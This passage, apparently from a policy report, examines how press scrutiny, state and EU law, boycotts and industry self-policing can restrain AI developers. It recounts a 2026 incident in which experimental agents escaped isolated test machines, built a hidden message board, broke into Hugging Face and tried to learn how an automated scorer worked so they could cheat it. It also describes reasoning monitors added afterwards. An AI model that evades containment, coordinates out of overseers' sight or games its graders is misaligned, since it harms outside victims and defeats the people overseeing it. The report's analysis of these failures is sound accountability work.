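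Monitors can sometimes work from public documents alone. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published safety framework with its release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required and had therefore broken California law. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The group could make the complaint without inside information because California requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

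### What the law offers

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Yes, for staff who handle the gravest risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None of its own |
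| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under its code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | None | None fixed, but courts could order reinstatement and double back pay | Yes, if it passes |

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include catastrophes, model thefts or losses of control that kill or injure someone, and deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and the state said it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue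 AI hacks*).

Incidents that do meet the threshold may never become public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that state officials can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators may receive copies without the passages companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. A customer deciding whether to leave a careless developer will therefore learn little from SB 53's reports. According to another law firm, O'Melveny, members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer.

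The Act's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Journalists are not on the list. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the developer retaliates, they can sue and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins. Other employees in California must rely on general labour law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking but gives less protection to those who report a danger that is legal.

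New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual one. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's rules are stricter on paper. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. It can also protect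 someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

No US federal law gives AI workers comparable protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who warn managers, federal agencies or Congress about dangers from AI, even when the conduct they report is legal. The bill does not appear to have passed Congress by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The next Congress may be more interested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that the incoming Democratic majority plans to investigate. A proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting.

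There has been little enforcement so far. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue and will hardly slow anyone. The EU's fines of up to 3% could hurt more, but a rich developer could pay them and keep training.

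### What reporters risk

Confidentiality agreements can silence people long after they leave a company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, thought he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the promise. This is one of the clearest cases of a news report changing an AI company's conduct, although the company changed only its contracts, with no visible effect on how fast it developed AI.

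A 2016 US federal law gives people immunity from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover sending the same document to a newspaper.

Defamation suits are a smaller danger for people who tell the truth, since a developer that sues in the United States has to show that the statement was false. If the court treats the developer as a public figure, the developer must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Defending against even a weak suit is expensive, though California lets defendants in suits over public issues ask for early dismissal and recover their legal costs. Rivals take a further risk, because a company can sue a competitor for false advertising.

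An employee who reports misconduct may also lose their job, and the company can cite another reason. OpenAI and the employees it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about whether they were dismissed for their contact with evaluators. These risks make it safer to go to an authority than to the press. But reports to an authority reach fewer people, and in California they are also exempt from public records requests.

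### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had warning signs nearly seven weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training experimental models in isolated virtual computers, many of which were supposed to have no internet access. On 12 May an AI agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and the note grew into an unauthorised message board. On 26 May agents found a way to reach the internet through the same store. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

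On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the store out of service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. On 10 July they found leaked credentials for Hugging Face, and over the next three days they broke into its servers. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

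Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack. When its staff tried to analyze the attack records with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers.

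OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. It admitted this publicly the next day.

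The first public explanation of why the agents targeted Hugging Face was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that they were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis. It found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

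OpenAI had asked the two groups to investigate and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, but limited the analysis to 7–13 July. Only OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the missed warnings in May and June. Forlini notes that this report omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. The public got a detailed account within about six weeks, but it came from a company investigating itself and from outsiders who relied on the material the company gave them.

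| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's actions | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | Stops the tests, restricts research and admits responsibility | |
| 7 August | Says Astra may have critical cyber capabilities | |
| August | | A coalition of 15 states demands answers |
| 18 August | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold | |
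| 26 August | Publishes its report | METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run | |
| 3 September | Releases Astra | |
| September | | California issues a subpoena, a senator opens an inquiry and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms one |
| 16 November | | California sues |

Officials sometimes got the facts wrong too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which it had only used internally. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the breach. At the end of that month, the FTC, which handles consumer protection and competition, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the admission can't have prompted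 it.

California's lawsuit is the most serious official response. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, claims that don't depend on SB 53's reporting threshold. The attorney general's office also says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the attack and other incidents. The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The suit came four months after Hugging Face's disclosure, and in the 12-month example above, that delay would already make it too late to change who wins the race.

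### How much of the slowdown did publicity cause?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack, evidence about Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its internal research. It did not mention bad press, but few companies would admit that bad press had influenced them.

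The timing suggests that publicity was not the main cause of the pause. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, before it knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face and before any newspaper could have reported it. The pause was over by the time OpenAI announced it. OpenAI restarted its largest run before the subpoena and the Senate inquiry, so neither can have caused the delay, although managers may have expected something similar.

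Part of the slowdown had a separate cause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development after internal tests in early August indicated that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI would have had that evidence even if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

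One comparison suggests the opposite. When the agents disabled the software store on 4 July, nobody outside OpenAI knew, and the company repaired the fault and resumed testing within days. After the attack became public, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. But the attack was also much more serious, and by then OpenAI understood how the agents were communicating, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity.

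OpenAI connected the two investigations because Hugging Face told it about the cancelled credentials, which Hugging Face could have done in a private call. The public disclosure probably made it harder for OpenAI to hide its role afterwards. A company also has more reason to make its response look serious when it knows outsiders will examine it, so the disclosure may have lengthened the pause, but nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to say by how much.

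Even if publicity caused the whole slowdown, it was modest. Stopping all work for two weeks in a 12-month project offsets a speed advantage of about 4%. If OpenAI would otherwise have started its largest run on 21 July, the hold lasted 38 days, and a complete stop of that length would offset about 10%. The real loss was smaller because OpenAI kept running smaller-scale training and evaluations (Fortune, 2026). It also released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips.

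Some of the burdens will last longer. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. When the system raises its most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes in conduct address the failure that let the attack go unnoticed.

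OpenAI's political position changed as well. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, a broader California safety bill. Publicity is a more plausible cause here, since a company facing angry legislators has good reason to propose rules it can accept. The amendment would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI would no longer bear the cost of monitoring alone.

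### QuitGPT

Bad press can reduce a developer's revenue if customers leave, business buyers delay contracts or investors ask for better terms. Consumers are the easiest of these groups to observe. In January 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel ChatGPT in protest at a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Donald Trump, and at the use of AI by US immigration authorities. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms Anthropic had refused.

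The QuitGPT campaign claimed more than 4 million participants. Cooper (2026), in *Why Millions are Boycotting AI as Debate Rages Over Its Ethical Use*, compares this with OpenAI's figures of 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers. If every participant had been a subscriber who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 8% of its subscriptions. If participants were no more likely to subscribe than other users, about 220,000 of them would have been subscribers, or 0.4% of all subscribers. The number who cancelled may be lower still, because the campaign counted people who had "taken action", which need not mean cancelling.

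Independent data show a sharp reaction over a few days. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that US users removed the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, while new downloads fell by 13%. *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, in the Imperial College student newspaper Felix, reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. These figures don't show how many people cancelled a subscription, stayed away, or would have left anyway. In Felix's own Instagram poll, two-thirds of respondents said that the Pentagon deal had made them abandon ChatGPT, but the newspaper's followers are a small group who chose whether to answer.

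A more dramatic figure is weak evidence that the boycott worked. Cooper cites the data firm Apptopia's finding that ChatGPT's share of US users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the 12 months to January 2026. Almost all of that fall came before the campaign began. Google's Gemini nearly doubled its share in the same period while Claude's fell, so users were not simply moving to the company with the strictest reputation.

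OpenAI changed its conduct on one point. Within days of announcing the Pentagon agreement, Sam Altman said that the company would add explicit limits on domestic surveillance, and he admitted to employees that the hasty deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees, journalists and civil liberties groups were objecting at the same time as customers, so the boycott alone doesn't explain the change. The campaign won nothing on its original complaint. OpenAI replied that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and accused QuitGPT of making misleading claims.

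There is no sign that the campaign slowed OpenAI's research. Its aims did not include slower research or more safety testing, so it is an imperfect test of a sanction on an unsafe developer. It shows that customers can react within a day if a news story is simple and another app is free to download. But such easy switching also limits the pressure on the industry as a whole. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne, quoted by Cooper, called the campaign "somewhat performative" because it singled out OpenAI. She noted that people who left ChatGPT for Microsoft's Copilot would still be using OpenAI's technology.

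### When boycotts win concessions

Brayden King examined boycotts of large US companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Roughly a quarter of the boycotts that national newspapers covered won some concession. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted more media attention and when their sales or reputation were already declining. King argues that boycotts work mostly by threatening a company's reputation, since they seldom reduce sales by much.

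The one-in-four figure probably overstates how often boycotts in general succeed, because King found his cases in newspapers, and campaigns that get no newspaper coverage have even less chance. A concession can also be small. QuitGPT fits the pattern reasonably well, because OpenAI changed its most heavily criticised contract while it was losing market share, although its total number of users was still growing.

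King's findings suggest that a boycott over AI safety would work best against a developer whose position is already declining. This makes boycotts less useful for slowing a race, where the most important target is often the leader. A leader with growing sales can wait for media coverage to fade. It may still make a minor concession, such as publishing a test result, which would be useful if the test was a good one.

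### Can the media stand in for a regulator?

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir, Han and colleagues, 2025) models developers, users, regulators and media commentators, each of whom tends to copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Commentators can investigate developers or regulators, and users can decide whether to trust an AI system on the commentators' advice. The researchers also had language models play these roles. The paper finds that the media can act as a "soft" regulator where official regulation is missing, but only if good commentary takes few enough resources, or brings enough reward, for someone to keep producing it.

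A simpler calculation than theirs illustrates both halves of that result. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves a developer *g*, that journalists expose it with probability *q*, and that a share *u* of its revenue *R* then disappears. Caution pays when

*q·u·R* > *g*

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue could save $200 million by skipping a precaution. If exposure would cost it 8% of revenue ($800 million), the highest estimate for QuitGPT's effect on subscriptions, taking the precaution is more profitable when the chance of exposure is above 25%. If exposure would cost it 0.4% of revenue ($40 million), skipping the precaution is more profitable even if exposure is certain.

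Newspapers also need enough to gain from investigating. Suppose an investigation costs a newspaper *k*, always uncovers misconduct where there is any, and is worth five times *k* if it produces a story. The newspaper gains from investigating a developer only if the chance that the developer is unsafe is above one in five. If scrutiny makes most developers careful, investigations are no longer worth their cost, and developers can start cutting corners again with less fear of exposure. A newspaper that reprints a company's announcement saves the cost of investigating, but its readers learn only what the company chose to tell them. Public funding for investigations, or a law that makes developers publish more, would keep some scrutiny going when newspapers have little to gain from it.

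## Why participants leave a boycott or never join

Free riding can undermine a boycott because a company that refuses to deal with an unsafe developer bears the loss of that trade alone, while everyone the developer endangers shares the benefit. The temptation to free ride is especially strong in the AI industry because the largest suppliers own shares in the developers they would have to refuse. A company that refuses a powerful partner may also face retaliation that costs it far more than the lost trade.

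### The incentive to let others refuse

Suppose ten companies trade with an unsafe developer. Each company that refuses to trade loses 1 but makes all ten safer, which is worth 0.3 to each. If all ten refuse, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. If one keeps trading while the other nine refuse, it gains 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. Each company does better by continuing to trade, whatever the others do, but if they all continue, they gain nothing.

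Rival developers have even more to lose, because a developer that slows itself to punish a competitor may let a third win the race. In the earlier example of a strong sanction, the unsafe developer needed 124 rounds to finish and the punisher needed 111. A second careful developer that did not punish would finish in 100 and take the whole prize. Han and colleagues call such a player a second-order free rider, since it behaves safely but contributes nothing to enforcement. In one version of their model, an outside institution imposes the penalty, so no developer has to slow itself to punish another, but the model leaves out the institution's costs.

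The calculation changes if a boycott works only once enough companies join. Suppose at least seven of the ten companies must refuse, success is worth 3 to each of them, and refusing still costs 1. One company's refusal makes a difference only if exactly six of the other nine refuse, so refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one third. If the other nine decide independently and are equally likely to refuse, the chance is at most about 27%. No company can then expect to gain by refusing, even though a successful boycott would leave each refuser 2 better off.

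If a pledge takes effect only when seven companies have signed, no company has to risk refusing alone. The researchers who boycotted KAIST had similar protection because they published all their names at once. But such a pledge is an agreement among companies, and antitrust law may forbid it.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that it, too, will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. By his account, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A developer that believes this will be reluctant to give up speed to punish another developer.

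### What keeps a member in

Members who deal with each other repeatedly can hold a boycott together by making anyone who breaks it lose future benefits. Suppose a member can gain *g* once by breaking the boycott, for example by taking the target's order. If it stays, it receives benefits worth *v* in every later period. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Its future benefits are worth *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, so it stays if

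*g* ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) · *v*

With *g* = 5 and *v* = 1, leaving is worth 5. At *δ* = 0.9, staying is worth 9, so members stay. At *δ* = 0.8, staying is worth only 4, so they leave.

A race that might end soon lowers *δ*, because benefits that depend on the group's survival are worth nothing after the race is over. If members care about the future as much as the present and the race has probability *h* of ending after each period, *δ* = 1 − *h*.

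| Chance that the race ends after each period | Expected length of the race | *δ* | Largest one-off gain the group can withstand (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 periods | 0.95 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 periods | 0.90 | 9 |
| 17% | 6 periods | 0.83 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 periods | 0.80 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 periods | 0.50 | 1 |

If a period is three months, a boycott whose members face a temptation of 5 will hold only if they expect the race to last at least 18 months. A known finishing date makes a boycott even harder to sustain, because nobody has a reason to stay in during the last period. Nobody then has future cooperation to protect in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The temptation may also grow as the finish approaches, since an unsafe developer that is close to winning will pay more for the missing input.

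The condition also assumes that the others notice the breach at once. Suppose a chip supplier sells to the target through a reseller and nobody finds out for two periods. At *δ* = 0.9 the supplier gains 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 and later loses benefits worth only 8.1, so a group that would have held with prompt detection breaks.

Finally, *v* includes only what a member loses by leaving. If the other members continue the boycott, a company that leaves still gets most of the added safety, so the threat of losing it does little to deter the company from leaving. The group needs to be able to take away something else, such as shared information, a certificate that customers demand, or the company's good reputation.

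### Suppliers that own shares in developers

Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders are also two of its main suppliers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake and $1.8 billion to Google's.

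Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a refusal by Amazon reduced that price by 10%, Amazon would lose nearly $16 billion on its Anthropic shares, about as much as the $16.8 billion that AI Central says the stake added to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon would also lose sales. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised roughly $800 billion to its various suppliers of computing power.

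| Company | Stake in a developer | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, and a commitment to invest $5 billion in Anthropic | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares | Cloud computing and chips |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | A commitment to invest $10 billion in Anthropic | Chips |

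Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI (AI Central) and, like Nvidia, has made commitments to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), so it would lose from a successful sanction against either company. Google trains its own frontier models, so a refusal that slowed Anthropic would help that part of its business and hurt another.

These shareholders also have little formal power to demand more precautions. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust elects most of the board. An unhappy investor can sell, but a large sale would reduce the value of its remaining shares.

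Future investment offers more leverage. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon has promised to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic, and Google up to $30 billion, part of which it paid at the listing. Fortune reports that Google's $30 billion depends on milestones. If investors made safety tests a milestone in such a deal, they could withhold money from a careless developer without breaking their contract.

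A supplier with no stake in a developer would be freer to refuse to work with it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, sells Anthropic computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX cancelled, it would lose $15 billion a year in revenue unless it found another customer. Outsiders might also doubt its motives, because it would gain from slowing a competitor.

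Cross-ownership does have one advantage, which is that a developer with a share in its rival loses less if the rival wins. In the two-player race model, suppose a developer owns a share *k* of the other. If we again leave out the smaller payoffs, caution does better against an even mix of careful and unsafe rivals when

*p_r* > 1 − (1 + *k*)/((3 − *k*)·*s*)

With *s* = 1.5 and a stake the size of Google's, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.74. So the stake that discourages a supplier from punishing a developer also makes the supplier slightly less eager to race against the developer.

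### Deciding who is unsafe

The companies best placed to organise a boycott of OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face had similar problems themselves. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported, and a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed or confirmed unauthorised intrusions by their models that year. A rule against dealing with any developer whose models had broken into someone else's systems would have covered four of the largest American developers.

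The incidents were not equally serious, so a boycott could in principle target the worst offender, but developers would disagree about how to rank the incidents. One might rank them by the number of organisations harmed, another by how many weeks the developer took to notice, and a third by whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings. Each company would probably favour the measure that makes its own record look best.

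A company that agrees to a boycott must also consider the chance that it will be the next target. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit of value a year from being able to sanction others and would lose 10 if it became the target. It should join only if it thinks its chance of becoming the target is below 10% a year. Few frontier developers could be confident of that after 2026.

Counting incidents also penalises developers that look for problems and disclose them. A company that never examined its test records would appear safer than one that found three intrusions and announced them. It would be fairer to judge what a developer did before and after an incident, such as whether it monitored its models during tests and how quickly it told the victims. Outsiders would need access to internal records to judge this.

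### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense over how the department could use Claude, and the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business. Anthropic was refusing a customer, not sanctioning an unsafe developer, but the case shows what an AI company can lose by refusing a powerful partner.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon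 used the model.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

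On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon's partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

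Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. Lin's order calls this ban a "secondary boycott", which pressures third parties to stop dealing with the target.

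OpenAI took over the classified work at the end of February. Cooper reports that its agreement also had limits, which OpenAI called red lines. They ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". On paper these resemble Anthropic's limits, which the Pentagon had just rejected, and this lends some support to the view that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. But the two sets of terms may differ in who decides whether a use breaks them, which was a large part of the dispute.

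The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

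Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | One federal district judge | Three judges of the federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
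| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's control over the model created a risk, whatever its motives |

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and had no reasonable basis to think the company would sabotage its own model. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had good intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court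 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to hire another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

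The Washington case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

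Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. No court has confirmed that figure, but if it is right, the refusal cost Anthropic at least ten times the full value of its $200 million agreement. Its customers also face risks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors relying on Claude could breach their contracts or have their work disrupted.

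Retaliation of this kind would break many boycotts that could survive the loss of trade. In the earlier example, a member with *δ* = 0.9 stays in because its future benefits are worth 9 and the trade it gives up is worth 5. If leaving would also spare it losses of another 5 from retaliation, leaving is worth 10, so the member leaves.

Anthropic could afford to hold out against the Pentagon. On 19 November, with the Pentagon's ban still in force, it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A data-labelling firm that lost most of its customers would probably have given in. A private developer has fewer ways to punish a refusal than a government does, since it cannot order other companies to stop dealing with the refuser. But the constitutional right that won Anthropic its case in California restrains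 only the government, so a supplier punished by a developer for speaking out would have to rely on other laws.

Other developers could have made the refusal much more effective by joining it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers gave up nothing. If every frontier developer had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had no frontier developer to replace Anthropic with.

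### How nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and used it to discipline careless members without asking anyone to give up trade. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants.

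The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other operators, to each plant about every two years. They watch the work for days and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the member companies' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly therefore has to face colleagues who know that it endangers theirs.

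The ratings also affect the cost of insurance. US rules require reactor owners to insure their plants against accidents. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and charges more for badly rated plants, so expulsion could threaten a plant's ability to operate. The insurer doesn't lose business by applying this penalty, which removes much of the temptation to free ride.

Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO then sent the plant's owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the regulator, because members listen to their peers partly to avoid harsher treatment from it.

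Safety improved in INPO's first decade or so. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to one or two in the early 1990s. But the regulator also tightened its rules in that period, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

### What happened without penalties

The US chemical industry adopted its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to accept the programme's principles and codes of practice, which covered pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. During the programme's first decade, there were no independent inspections and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

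In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their toxic emissions faster than companies outside it. They used government emissions records from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

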